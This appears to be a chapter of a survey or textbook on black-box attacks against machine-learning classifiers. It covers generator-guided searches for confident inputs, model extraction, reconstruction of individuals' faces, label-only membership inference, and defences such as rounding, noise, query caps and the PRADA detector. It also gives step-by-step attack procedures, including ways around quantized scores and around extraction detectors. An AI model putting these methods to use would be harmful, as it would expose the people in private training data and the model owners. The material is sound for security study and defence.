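### Records with a few dozen yes/no features

Records with a few dozen yes/no features should suffer less from this problem, partly because each feature has to contribute more to the confidence. Suppose a two-class linear model starts at 50 percent. To reach 99 percent, one class's score must exceed the other's by about 4.6. With 30 features, each must add 0.15 on average, so the search has to find features that the model strongly associates with the class. An ImageNet image has 196,608 values, so each would need to add only 0.00002 on average, and many changes too small to mean anything on their own could add up to near certainty.

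Yes/no features also prevent an attacker from using values far outside the training data. The attacker cannot multiply a purchase by eight, and any combination of 30 products is at least a possible basket. This protection requires the records to stay valid, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's default settings do not keep them valid.

A possible basket can still be very unusual. If no real customer buys more than five of the 30 products, only about 174,000 of the billion possible records (0.016 percent) are within that limit. A model trained only on such baskets might be highly confident about one that contained every product typical of a class. Even in the earlier shop example, which had only two products, half of the confident records were of a kind that real customers rarely produced.

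Short binary records may therefore have an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues attribute fooling images partly to the large number of input dimensions, which suggests that fewer dimensions would help, but they tested only images. Shokri and colleagues' attack succeeded after training on generated purchase records with 600 features, but this is only indirect evidence that those records resembled real ones. A direct test would compare, at several thresholds, how often products occur together in the kept records and in real records of the same class.

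## Searching through an image generator for confident outputs

A search that changes pixels directly can raise a classifier's confidence without producing anything that looks like a photograph. An attacker can avoid much of this problem by searching only among images that a generator can make. A generator is a model that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. It learns from photographs to produce similar images from random codes, and a small change to a code usually changes the image only slightly.

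The loop is the same as before, except that the attacker changes a code and sends the target model the picture the generator makes from it, so every candidate is already image-like. The attacker also has far fewer numbers to adjust. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches codes of 512 numbers, while the face pictures its target models accept have up to 150,528 values.

Patir and colleagues' generators, described earlier, learned only from the classifier's responses. The generators here learn from real images before the attack begins.

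### Copying a classifier with Black-Box Ripper

Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, used this kind of search for model extraction. Their attacker sees the target's probability vectors but has none of its training images. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a generator on a proxy dataset, a collection of other images whose classes differ from the target's. A ready-made generator also works.
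2. Pick one of the target's classes at random and search for a code whose image the target assigns to that class with high confidence. Repeat this to get more images.
3. Train a surrogate to return the same probability vectors as the target for these images.

Step 2 uses an evolutionary search that starts with 30 codes whose entries are random numbers between −3 and 3. The attacker queries the target with the images generated from all 30 and keeps the ten codes that score best. The attacker then replaces the other 20 with copies of these ten, each altered with random noise. This repeats until the best code passes a threshold, for at most ten rounds.

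The score is the sum of the squared differences between the returned vector and a vector with 1 for the wanted class and 0 for the others. The search tries to lower this score and stops when it falls below 0.02. If the target gives 0.9 to the wanted class and 0.1 to one other class, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the confidence has to be slightly above 0.9. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over nine other classes, about 0.87 is enough. Bărbălău and colleagues call the score a mean squared error, although their formula is a sum. If their software divides by the ten classes, the required confidence would be only 0.58 to 0.68.

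A search that reaches the ten-round limit returns its best code, so the surrogate's training set may include images that never passed the threshold.

Each image takes at least 30 queries. Every further round adds 20, since the attacker already knows the scores of the ten surviving codes, so ten further rounds bring the total to 230. Generating 50,000 images would therefore take between 1.5 million and 11.5 million queries. Bărbălău and colleagues report no total and say they aimed for accuracy regardless of the number of queries.

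### Accuracy with related and unrelated proxy images

In the first test, the target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5 percent accuracy, and the proxy images came from CIFAR-100 classes that aren't in CIFAR-10. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. Knockoff Nets, an older method, uses the target to label the proxy images directly, while DeGAN trains a generator using the target's gradients.

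| Proxy classes | Knockoff Nets | DeGAN | Black-Box Ripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 59.5% | 69.9% |

Black-Box Ripper lost much less accuracy than the other two when the proxy images became less varied. The rows are not fully comparable, because Bărbălău and colleagues used one type of generator for 6 and 10 classes and another for 40 and 90. This may be why the result is better for 10 classes than for 40.

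The surrogates did well even though the search prefers confident images. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that real records tend to lie far from the decision boundary, which may explain this. Fidelity would be a stricter test of copying, but Bărbălău and colleagues did not report it.

For two other targets, they also trained surrogates on random images from the same generator. The target labelled these images, but the search had not selected them. One target classified grey pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the other recognized ten species of monkey. The clothing results below are for the larger of two target networks. A VAE is a type of generator that can replace a GAN.

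| Target (accuracy) | Generator and its training images | Random codes | Codes found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (94.2%) | VAE, CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| Clothing (94.2%) | GAN, CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Monkeys (77.4%) | GAN, cats and dogs | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| Monkeys (77.4%) | GAN, celebrity faces | 57.3% | 69.4% |

With the search, faces were only about two points worse than cats and dogs as a proxy dataset for copying a monkey classifier. Without it, the difference was almost eight points, so the search made up for most of the disadvantage of using an unrelated dataset. These are single runs, however, and a gap of two points could be chance.

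The comparison also favours the search, because the search uses 30 or more queries for every image in the training set and discards the other labelled images. With the same total number of queries, the random images might do better than they do in the table.

The generator did not stop the search from finding fooling images. One run began with a dog and ended with a picture that the target classified as a bald uakari, a red-faced monkey, with 99.98 percent confidence. Bărbălău and colleagues write that the picture "does not really resemble a monkey". The dog's snout had become a red stain roughly where the monkey's face would be. The surrogate could still learn from such pictures, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know what the training images looked like.

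### Reconstructing one person's face

In model inversion, the attacker has that second aim and wants a recognizable image of a class, such as the face of one person whom a target face-recognition model can identify. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, train a GAN on photographs of people who are not among the target's classes, then search for a latent code that generates a face the target classifies as the chosen person.

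Han and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent receives a random code and proposes a better one. The attacker generates a face from the proposed code, queries the target with it and calculates the reward. Over 40,000 episodes, the agent learns where in the generator's code space the target's confidence is high. Han and colleagues then select the agent's images with the highest confidence.

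The reward also depends on the gap between the chosen person and the closest rival. With the settings in their main experiments, it simplifies to

4 log(p_y) + 8 log(max(0.0000001, p_y − p_r)),

where p_y is the confidence in the chosen person and p_r is the highest probability for anyone else. A face with p_y = 0.5 and p_r = 0.3 gets about −15.6, and one with 0.9 and 0.05 gets −1.7. If someone else is ahead, with 0.4 compared with 0.3, the reward falls to about −134. The agent therefore has a strong reason to get the right person on top first, a condition that Shokri and colleagues' algorithm checks only when it decides whether to return a record.

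Li and colleagues put the number of queries at 80,000 per person, which is consistent with two queries per episode. The general form of the method scores two images per episode, one generated from the agent's proposal and one from a mixture of the proposal and the previous code. In the main experiments, the mixture contains none of the previous code, so the two images are identical and one query per episode, or 40,000 in total, should be enough.

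### Why a separate model scores the result

Han and colleagues test their reconstructions on a separate evaluation model, which is trained on the same private photographs as the target but has a different architecture. They report how often this model classifies a reconstruction as the intended person. The target's own confidence is not enough to show success, because the search is designed to raise it and a high value may only reflect a weakness in the target.

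In attacks on three networks that each recognize 1,000 celebrities, the evaluation model accepted 66, 80 and 79 percent of the reconstructions. An earlier attack that searched the codes with a genetic algorithm, also guided by confidence, reached 41, 57 and 53 percent. With a generator trained on a different set of faces, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the acceptance rate for the third network fell from 79 to 43 percent.

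Their results also show that searching for too long can lower accuracy. With a target model that recognized 50 people, the accuracy measured by the evaluation model stopped rising after 25,000 episodes and then fell, although the agent was still training to raise the target's confidence. With 200 people, this happened after 36,000 episodes. An attacker could not see the decline, because training an evaluation model requires the private photographs.

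A second model trained on the same data may share the target's weaknesses, though. Li and colleagues found that some of the faces produced by Han and colleagues' method were seriously distorted but still got high confidence from the evaluation model. Ho, Koh and colleagues tested this problem across 27 combinations of attack, target and generator in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025). They gave Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target person, and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person.

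The table compares the two measures for two attacks, PLGMI and IFGMI, each with two generators. MetFaces is a collection of faces from works of art.

| Attack | Generator's training images | Accepted by the evaluation model | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLGMI | CelebA celebrity photographs | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | FFHQ photographs | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| IFGMI | FFHQ photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
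| IFGMI | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the attacks in the study use the target's gradients, so these figures do not measure how much Han and colleagues' results are inflated. But they show that a generator that fits the private data poorly can still produce images that pass the usual test.

For one of the targets, the evaluation model accepted 89 percent of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. As a control, Ho and colleagues gave the same model real photographs of other people, each paired with a random name from the private data, and it accepted fewer than 1 percent. They conclude that many of the rejected reconstructions contain features that fool both the target and the evaluation model. The control doesn't rule out that some also contain real but incomplete information about the person, such as the shape of the face, which would raise the evaluation model's confidence without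 being enough for Gemini to accept them.

Gemini makes mistakes too. Ho and colleagues had four people judge 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95 percent of those that people considered a match, but also 23 percent of those they didn't. In another comparison with human judgement, it wrongly accepted 15 percent, while the usual evaluation wrongly accepted 44 percent. Gemini seems to be more accurate than the usual evaluation, but its acceptance rates may still be too high.

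### Face reconstruction with fewer queries

Li and colleagues reduced the number of queries by first training a rough copy of the target. Their method, SMILE, sends 2,500 generated faces to the target and trains the copy, called a surrogate, on the target's outputs. The attacker then searches the surrogate with gradients, which takes no queries to the target, and uses the resulting code to start a search of about 1,000 queries on the target. This last search still looks for codes that raise the target's confidence in the chosen person.

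| Method | Queries for one person | Queries for 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (Mirror) | 120,000 | 1.1 million |
| Han and colleagues | 80,000 | 4 million |
| SMILE | 3,500 | 52,500 |

SMILE would cost $3.50 per person and Han and colleagues' method $80, at a tenth of a cent per query, which is the low end of the commercial prices Li and colleagues cite. On a network that recognizes 8,631 people, SMILE's accuracy was 39 to 44 percent with one generator and 69 to 74 percent with another, compared with 43 and 63 percent for Han and colleagues' method. The reported percentages are consistent with a test on 49 people, so some of these differences amount to only one or two faces. SMILE's main advantage on this target is its lower cost. All these accuracy figures come from evaluation models of the kind that Ho and colleagues criticize.

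SMILE also limits how far each code can move from the generator's usual range. Even a generator trained on photographs can produce distorted pictures from extreme codes, and Li and colleagues report that the limit largely prevents this.

The generator's training images strongly affect which people the attacker can find images for. When Li and colleagues sent 20,000 faces from a CelebA generator to the same network, 66 percent of the 8,631 people were never the top prediction, and only 9 percent were the top prediction at least five times. Sending twice as many faces barely helped, because the network assigned most of the new ones to people who already had many. A generator trained on the more varied FFHQ photographs covered more people, while a better generator trained on the same images made little difference.

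Other recent work changes the search method or the generator. *PPO-MI* (2025) applies another form of reinforcement learning to black-box inversion and claims to use queries more efficiently. *DiffMI* (2025) searches the codes of a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture by gradually removing the noise. With black-box access, only a search that made fine-grained changes to the codes worked. It came close to the accuracy of the version that used gradients but needed more queries.

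### Data-free extraction and uncertain images

Data-free extraction attacks, which start without images like the target's training data, choose queries to be informative rather than to get confident outputs. A common method, DFME, trains a generator from scratch during the attack to make images for which the surrogate's and target's outputs differ. This focuses queries on what the surrogate has not learned yet, but the generator's first few thousand images are close to noise.

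To avoid this slow start, *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a ready-made diffusion model. It searches the model's codes for images that give the target's output the highest entropy, which are the images a confidence threshold rejects. The attacker then makes several slightly altered versions of each code found. This resembles Truex and colleagues' cube, but the attacker queries every altered version instead of copying a label.

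The table shows how often the surrogate agreed with the target when the attacker could see the full probabilities.

| Dataset | Queries | Knockoff Nets | DFME | DiMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2,000 | 51.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100,000 | 93.5% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 41.2% | 33.5% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 83.5% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 19.5% | 9.2% | 28.4% |
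| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 60.2% | 46.8% | 65.1% |

DiMEx had a large lead at 2,000 queries. By 100,000, its lead over DFME had practically disappeared on SVHN and CIFAR-10, though not on CIFAR-100. Thesia and Suthar also report results for targets that return only a label, but they don't explain how the search works there. A label alone gives every image an entropy of zero, so the search would have nothing to maximize. They don't compare the search with random images from Stable Diffusion, so the early lead may come entirely from the generator.

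Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, generate images without a search. They give Stable Diffusion one prompt for each of the target's class names, such as "a photo of a church", and make 200,000 images per dataset. They first train the surrogate on these images, using the class names as labels. They then query the target with a subset that has equal numbers from each class, selected without regard to the target's confidence, and train the surrogate further on the returned labels.

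Their results for older methods look too low. They report 10.5 percent accuracy for DFME on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 label-only queries, which is about the level of guessing, while Thesia and Suthar report 25.1 percent agreement with the target after 2,000. Both used the same types of network for the target and the surrogate, and the difference between accuracy and agreement is unlikely to explain such a gap. Claims of a large improvement over DFME therefore depend partly on how well each group ran it.

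### Telling the generator's knowledge from the target's

On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues' surrogate was 80.6 percent accurate before any queries to the target and 87.9 percent accurate after 200,000, compared with about 93 percent for the target. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 45.5 percent with no queries to 60.5 percent with 150,000. Most of the accuracy therefore came from Stable Diffusion and the class names, which were enough to build a fairly good CIFAR-10 classifier without attacking the target.

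When Shi and colleagues left out the training on class names, the CIFAR-100 surrogate reached 43.4 percent, slightly less than the surrogate built without queries. The two surrogates differ in their number of training images as well as in their labels, so the comparison is rough.

An experiment could separate the contributions by training four surrogates with the same generator and network:

| Images | Labels | What the result measures |
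|---|---|---|
| Prompted by class name | Class names, no queries | What the generator already knows |
| Prompted by class name | The target's answers | What the target's labels add |
| Random codes | The target's answers | A baseline for the search |
| Codes found by the search | The target's answers | What the search adds |

The last two surrogates should use the same total number of queries, and both should train on every image the target has labelled. Measuring agreement on images that the target misclassifies would also help, because a surrogate can learn what a cat looks like from the generator but needs the target's outputs to learn which cats the target classifies as dogs.

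The method in the first row is impossible if the attacker doesn't know what the classes mean. A face-recognition service might label a person "class 417", and no prompt can produce that person's face from the number. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the generator wasn't trained on images of the people under attack. It supplied only the general appearance of faces, so the details that distinguished one person from another had to come from the target model's outputs.

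If a generator was trained on public photographs, its training data may already include the person being reconstructed. *DiffMI* tested the effect of this overlap by attacking 1,000 images from the dataset its generator was trained on, and found little benefit. Another control would be to have the same judge compare random faces from the generator with people in the private data. The judge will accept some of these pairs by chance, and only attack successes above that rate are evidence that the target model revealed a face.

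## Withholding confidence values and detecting the search

A confidence search relies on the probabilities the target model returns, so a service can hinder it by returning less information. Truex and colleagues call this API hardening. The operator can add noise to the probability vector, return only its largest entries or the label, or limit each user's queries. Model hardening happens during training, for example by pruning a decision tree so that it overfits less. Most tests of these defences measure how well an attacker can still infer membership or copy the model, so they give little evidence of how much the defences slow the search.

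### What reaches the attacker

The Google Cloud service described at the start returns a confidence for every class to whoever sends the request, which is often the model owner's own app. Shokri and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to reach the model only through such an app, and then sees only what its developer passes on. For example, the cancer centre could receive all three probabilities from Google and show its users only "stable disease". Li and Zhang (2021) write in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* that real applications rarely give access to confidence scores.

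An owner can therefore withhold the scores without any change by the cloud provider, but users also lose the information in them. Truex and colleagues compare a hospital service that reports only "this mass is cancerous" with one that reports a 56 percent chance of cancer. A doctor who saw the 56 percent figure would probably order another test, but might not if the service gave only the diagnosis.

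### The top class with its probability

Returning only the predicted class and its probability doesn't affect the basic loop at all, because the loop only needs max(p).

Returning only the top class and its probability does hinder a search for one particular class. Suppose an attacker wants a record labelled "stable" and the model's full output for a candidate is 0.10 for remission, 0.15 for stable and 0.75 for relapse. The attacker sees only "relapse, 0.75". If a change to the record raises "stable" to 0.20 and lowers "remission" to 0.05, the attacker sees the same output and can't tell that the change helped. The attacker could instead raise the probability of whichever class is on top and sort the resulting records by label. This may be enough with three classes, but with 100 some classes may never come out on top. The defence therefore mainly protects the classes that were already hardest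 to reach with Shokri and colleagues' search.

*ES Attack* (2020) tested this kind of restriction on model extraction using synthetic images. Returning only the largest probabilities reduced the copy's accuracy from 80.8 to 69.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 93.2 to 88.8 percent on house numbers. Rounding the probabilities lowered accuracy by less than one point on each. On handwritten digits, the copy was three to five points more accurate with each defence than without, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

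### Rounding and plateaus

Rounding the confidence values hides small improvements. The table uses invented numbers to show a hill-climbing search through eight records, each of which the model scores higher than the one before.

| Record | True confidence | Three decimals | Two decimals | One decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0121 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0138 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.0262 | 0.026 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
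| 4 | 0.0474 | 0.047 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.0830 | 0.083 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.1310 | 0.131 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.1920 | 0.192 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.2630 | 0.263 | 0.26 | 0.3 |

With three decimals, the attacker sees all seven improvements. Rounding to two decimals hides one of them, and rounding to one decimal hides four, including the first three. Rounding affects the early part of the search most, because a random record in a 100-class model starts at a confidence of around 0.01. It also raises the effective threshold. Shokri and colleagues' pseudocode requires a confidence strictly above 0.2. With one decimal, the lowest qualifying value is 0.3, which corresponds to a true confidence of at least 0.25.

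A search that accepts ties keeps moving on a plateau, where the reported confidence stays the same, but it moves at random. The earlier example with ten yes/no features gives a rough idea of how many queries this takes. The record starts with five features that match the pattern, and the confidence rises with each further match. The attacker flips one feature per query and undoes a flip only if the reported confidence falls.

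| Number of matches at which the reported confidence first rises | Average queries to match all ten |
|---|---|
| 6 (no rounding) | 23 |
| 8 | 57 |
| 9 | 165 |
| 10 | 1,180 |

Moderate rounding makes this search only about two and a half times as long. Rounding becomes a serious obstacle when the plateau covers nearly the whole climb, as in the last row, where the attacker gets no guidance from the output until the search is over. An attacker who rejects ties and flips one feature at a time would never leave the starting record in any of the last three rows.

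### Rounded scores in face reconstruction

Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding as a defence against their face-reconstruction attack, which Tramèr and colleagues later ran on a copy of a model. When they rounded the target model's confidence to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognizable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image. They concluded that rounding was a simple and effective defence.

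That attack estimates how each pixel affects the confidence by changing the pixel very slightly. The resulting changes in confidence are tiny, so rounding hides them especially well. Rounding would hide less from a search that changes many features at once. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapts to the rounding.

Andy Adler had already shown how an attacker might adapt. His targets were face-recognition systems that compare a new picture with a stored template, a compact description of one person's face, and return a match score. An industry group, the BioAPI consortium, had recommended that such systems report only quantized scores, which means scores rounded to fixed levels. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, got around this by making part of the picture worse on purpose:

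1. Start with the face from a collection of other people's photographs that gets the highest match score.
2. Add noise to one quarter of the picture until the reported score just drops by one level.
3. Try small changes in the diagonally opposite quarter. Even a slight improvement can now push the score back over the step.
4. Keep the best change, remove the noise and repeat.

The same idea works with probabilities. Suppose a change would raise a record's true confidence from 0.131 to 0.142. The service would report 0.1 both times. If the attacker first alters other features to lower the true confidence to 0.0499, a change of the same strength raises it to about 0.055, and the reported value rises from 0.0 to 0.1. This works better with pictures than with short yes/no records, because the attacker can adjust noise in a picture very finely.

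Adler ran the search on five faces at three quantization levels, using a commercial recognition program. He converted each match score into the probability that two pictures show the same person. For a representative face, this probability rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with practically no quantization, to 0.997 at the middle level and to 0.978 at the coarsest. At the coarsest level, one step could change the probability by up to 10.6 percentage points. That level offered some protection, since a system set to accept 1 percent of impostors would have rejected the resulting picture. Each run took 135,000 comparisons, and Adler expected longer runs to do better.

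Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, recommended that biometric systems answer only yes or no, but even that may not be enough. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) reports an attack that recovers a template almost exactly from accept-or-reject answers and then generates a high-resolution face from it. The attacker has to submit a large number of templates directly, which someone who can only hold a photograph up to a camera can't do.

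### Noise and temperature

If a service adds noise to the probabilities, some records below the threshold pass by chance. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. A record with a true confidence of 0.75 then passes 16 percent of the time, and one at 0.85 fails equally often. If the attacker proposes ten records at 0.75 for every one at 0.85, about 65 percent of the kept records have a true confidence below the threshold.

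Noise interferes with hill climbing in another way, because the search compares each new score with the best so far. If a record with a true confidence of 0.20 happens to score 0.26, the search will reject a later record that is correctly scored at 0.24.

An attacker can average out the noise by querying the same record several times. Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 queries, which would raise the average from 156 queries per purchase record to 3,900. The service can prevent this by always adding the same noise to its answers for the same record. The attacker would then have to average over slightly different records, whose true confidences also differ.

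Raising the temperature of the model's last layer is a limited defence. The service divides all class scores by a number t greater than 1 before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more equal. At t = 5, the vector (0.05, 0.91, 0.04) becomes about (0.267, 0.477, 0.256), which fails a threshold of 0.8. But the attacker can lower the threshold. An attacker who knows t and sees the whole vector can also recover the original by raising each entry to the power of t and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Rounding the flattened values would make the recovered vector much less exact.

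### Searching with labels only

When a service returns only a label, an attacker can still collect records that the model assigns to class c, but a record just inside the class boundary gets the same label as one deep inside the class.

An input's distance to the boundary can take the place of its confidence. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* shows that for a two-class logistic regression, this distance equals log(p/(1 − p)) divided by the length of the model's weight vector. In the earlier one-feature example, where the weight is 10, an input 0.3 above the boundary has log(p/(1 − p)) = 10 × 0.3 = 3, so its confidence is 0.953. The paper argues that roughly the same relationship should hold for neural networks.

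A simple way to estimate the distance is to add random noise to a record many times and count how often the label stays the same. With 100 queries per record, the estimated share has a standard error of at most 0.05. Doing this for each of 156 candidates in a climb would take 15,600 queries for one record and 468 million for 30,000 records. An attacker could avoid many of these queries by testing clear candidates fewer times than doubtful ones, but the search would still need far more queries than one that uses probabilities.

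Training a surrogate on the labels and searching that instead would probably take fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied small neural networks from labels alone with an average of 108,200 queries. The surrogate only has to be confident about roughly the same records as the target, not match its probabilities. Withholding probabilities therefore prevents threshold filtering on the service itself, but a confidence search on a copy may still be possible.

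### Shokri and colleagues' test of defences

Shokri and colleagues tested several of these defences on two neural networks they had trained themselves, each with 100 classes. One predicted purchase groups, and the other used records of hospital stays in Texas to predict each patient's main procedure. "Attack accuracy" is the share of right answers on a balanced membership test, where guessing would get 0.50.

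| Defence | Purchases: model accuracy | Purchases: attack accuracy | Hospital: model accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Top three classes with probabilities | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Top class with its probability | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Label only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
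| Temperature of 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Moderate regularization | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Strong regularization | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The regularization here is L2, which penalizes large parameters during training. A moderate amount made both models more accurate and considerably lowered the attack's accuracy. A strong amount reduced the attack almost to guessing, but lowered model accuracy by three percentage points on purchases and 20 on hospital stays. Truex and colleagues question how much such results reflect privacy protection and how much they reflect the model learning less from its data.

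The table covers only the final membership decision, for which the attacker queries the target once with a known record. Making a synthetic record takes many queries, each of which depends on small differences between earlier answers. Rounding to one decimal lowered the attack's accuracy by only two or three points, but it could still leave Algorithm 1 on a plateau at the start of nearly every run. Returning only the top class with its probability had a similarly small effect on the attack, and it doesn't affect the basic threshold filter.

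The effect of regularization on the search is harder to predict, and none of the experiments in the table measured it. Smaller parameters usually make a model's confidence change more slowly from one record to the next, so fewer records may reach a given threshold. The attacker could respond by lowering the threshold.

### Membership inference from labels

The simplest label-only attack calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. On a balanced test, its accuracy is

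1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records)/2.

For a purchase model that correctly classifies every training record and 66 percent of new ones, this is 0.67. Shokri and colleagues' label-only attack reached 0.66, so it may have learned little more than this rule.

Newer attacks do better by measuring how hard it is to change a record's label. Li and Zhang found that training records tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than other records. An attacker who alters a record until its label changes therefore gets much the same information as one who reads the confidence.

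*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* compared this approach with an attack that uses the probability vector, then repeated the comparison with MemGuard in place, a defence that changes the probabilities but never the predicted label. For these datasets, the label-only attack used 10,000 queries, adding random noise or flipping random features. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

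| Dataset | Correct label means member | Probability vector | Probability vector, with MemGuard | Label-only with noise, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Hospital stays | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Places visited | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Census | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

MemGuard reduced the attack that uses probabilities to guessing, at 50 percent, and had no effect on the attack that uses only labels. The paper calls such defences "confidence masking", because they hide a signal that is still present in the labels. The attacker using probabilities had not adapted to MemGuard, and would have done better than 50 percent by checking only whether the label was correct.

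Of Li and Zhang's two attacks, the boundary attack is particularly useful to an attacker without any data, because it only alters the record itself and needs neither shadow data nor a shadow model. In the transfer attack, the attacker needs a realistic shadow dataset, labels it with the target's answers, trains a shadow model on it and calculates that model's error on the record in question. Bob could use the boundary attack on Alice's record without first searching for confident patients, but he would still have to decide how large a distance counts as evidence of membership.

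These results may overstate how well the attacks work in practice. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few members at low false-positive rates, which is where Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating attacks. Returning only labels may still protect many people from confident identification, even if the attacks' average accuracy hardly falls.

### Query limits and prices

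*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* gives a price of about ten cents per 1,000 queries at the time. The table applies this price, a higher price of a dollar per 1,000, and the previously assumed cap of 10,000 queries a day to the query counts reported earlier.

| Goal | Queries | Cost at $0.10 per 1,000 | Cost at $1 per 1,000 | Days under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase record | 156 | $0.02 | $0.16 | under 1 |
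| 30,000 purchase records | 4.68 million | $468 | $4,680 | 468 |
| One fooling image for ViT-B/16 with SPOOF | 13,700 | $1.37 | $13.70 | 1.4 |
| One face with SMILE | 3,500 | $0.35 | $3.50 | under 1 |
| One face with reinforcement learning | 80,000 | $8 | $80 | 8 |
| One label-only membership decision about an image | 2,500 | $0.25 | $2.50 | under 1 |

Prices at this level would not deter an attacker who expects to gain much. The cap is a greater obstacle, but mainly for an attacker who wants a whole dataset. It does little to protect a single person whose face or membership in the training data is the target.

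A cap also applies to each account separately, and one attacker can open several. With 47 accounts, the attack would take ten days instead of 468. The label-only paper considers query limits an unsuitable defence for this reason. Truex and colleagues add that such limits require the provider to track and control users' queries, which isn't always practical. A large hospital may have good reasons to send 10,000 requests a day.

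### Detection from distances between queries

A service can also look for suspicious patterns in a client's queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector for model extraction that makes no judgement about individual queries. It relies on the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space roughly follows a normal distribution. They expected an ordinary client's queries to behave similarly, while an attacker who constructs each query from earlier ones produces some distances far too often. PRADA works as follows:

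1. For each new query, find the distance to the nearest stored query from the same client that the model assigned to the same class.
2. After more than 100 queries, collect these distances and drop the extreme ones.
3. Calculate the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is between 0 and 1 and is lower when the distances are less like a normal distribution.
4. Raise an alarm if it falls below a limit set by the provider.

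PRADA detected two attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. Both attacks sent 100 real images before switching to constructed ones. A third attack chose its first 5,000 images at random, and PRADA detected it soon afterward, at 5,560 queries.

The results were less clear on traffic signs. At the limit that gave no false alarms, PRADA missed one of four attacks. A stricter limit caught it but caused many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car that sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. These pictures resemble one another much as an attacker's queries do.

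Juuti and colleagues did not test PRADA on a confidence search, but the distances between queries suggest what it might detect. In Shokri and colleagues' purchase search, a proposal that flips k of the yes/no features is at a distance of √k from the record it came from. As k falls from 128 to 4, this distance takes only six values, about 11.3, 8, 5.7, 4, 2.8 and 2. If the model assigns both records to the same class, these values should appear as sharp peaks. Two independent random records differ in about 300 of the 600 features, so their distance varies smoothly around 17.3. PRADA might therefore catch the hill climb but miss the basic loop. In its own evaluation, uniformly random images even counted as ordinary traffic.

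An attacker who knows about the detector can hide the pattern among extra queries. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, this took three to ten extra queries for every query in the attack. At that rate, the purchase search would need 14 to 47 million more queries, so even a detector that attackers can evade may make a large search impractical.

Later extraction attacks avoid detection even though they were not designed to. *ES Attack* reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images and responded too slowly for a commercial service. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA assumes that a malicious client's queries come from clearly different distributions, such as real images mixed with altered ones, so it is insensitive to Knockoff Nets, which sends ordinary public pictures, and to DFME, which generates all its images. *D-ADD* also calls effective, easily deployed protection against the latest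 extraction attacks an unsolved problem.

A provider could instead refuse to answer queries that look nothing like the training data. This would stop many meaningless inputs from reaching the classifier, but the attacker would also learn from the refusals which records are unrealistic, and the confidence values don't reveal that.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

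P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in S).

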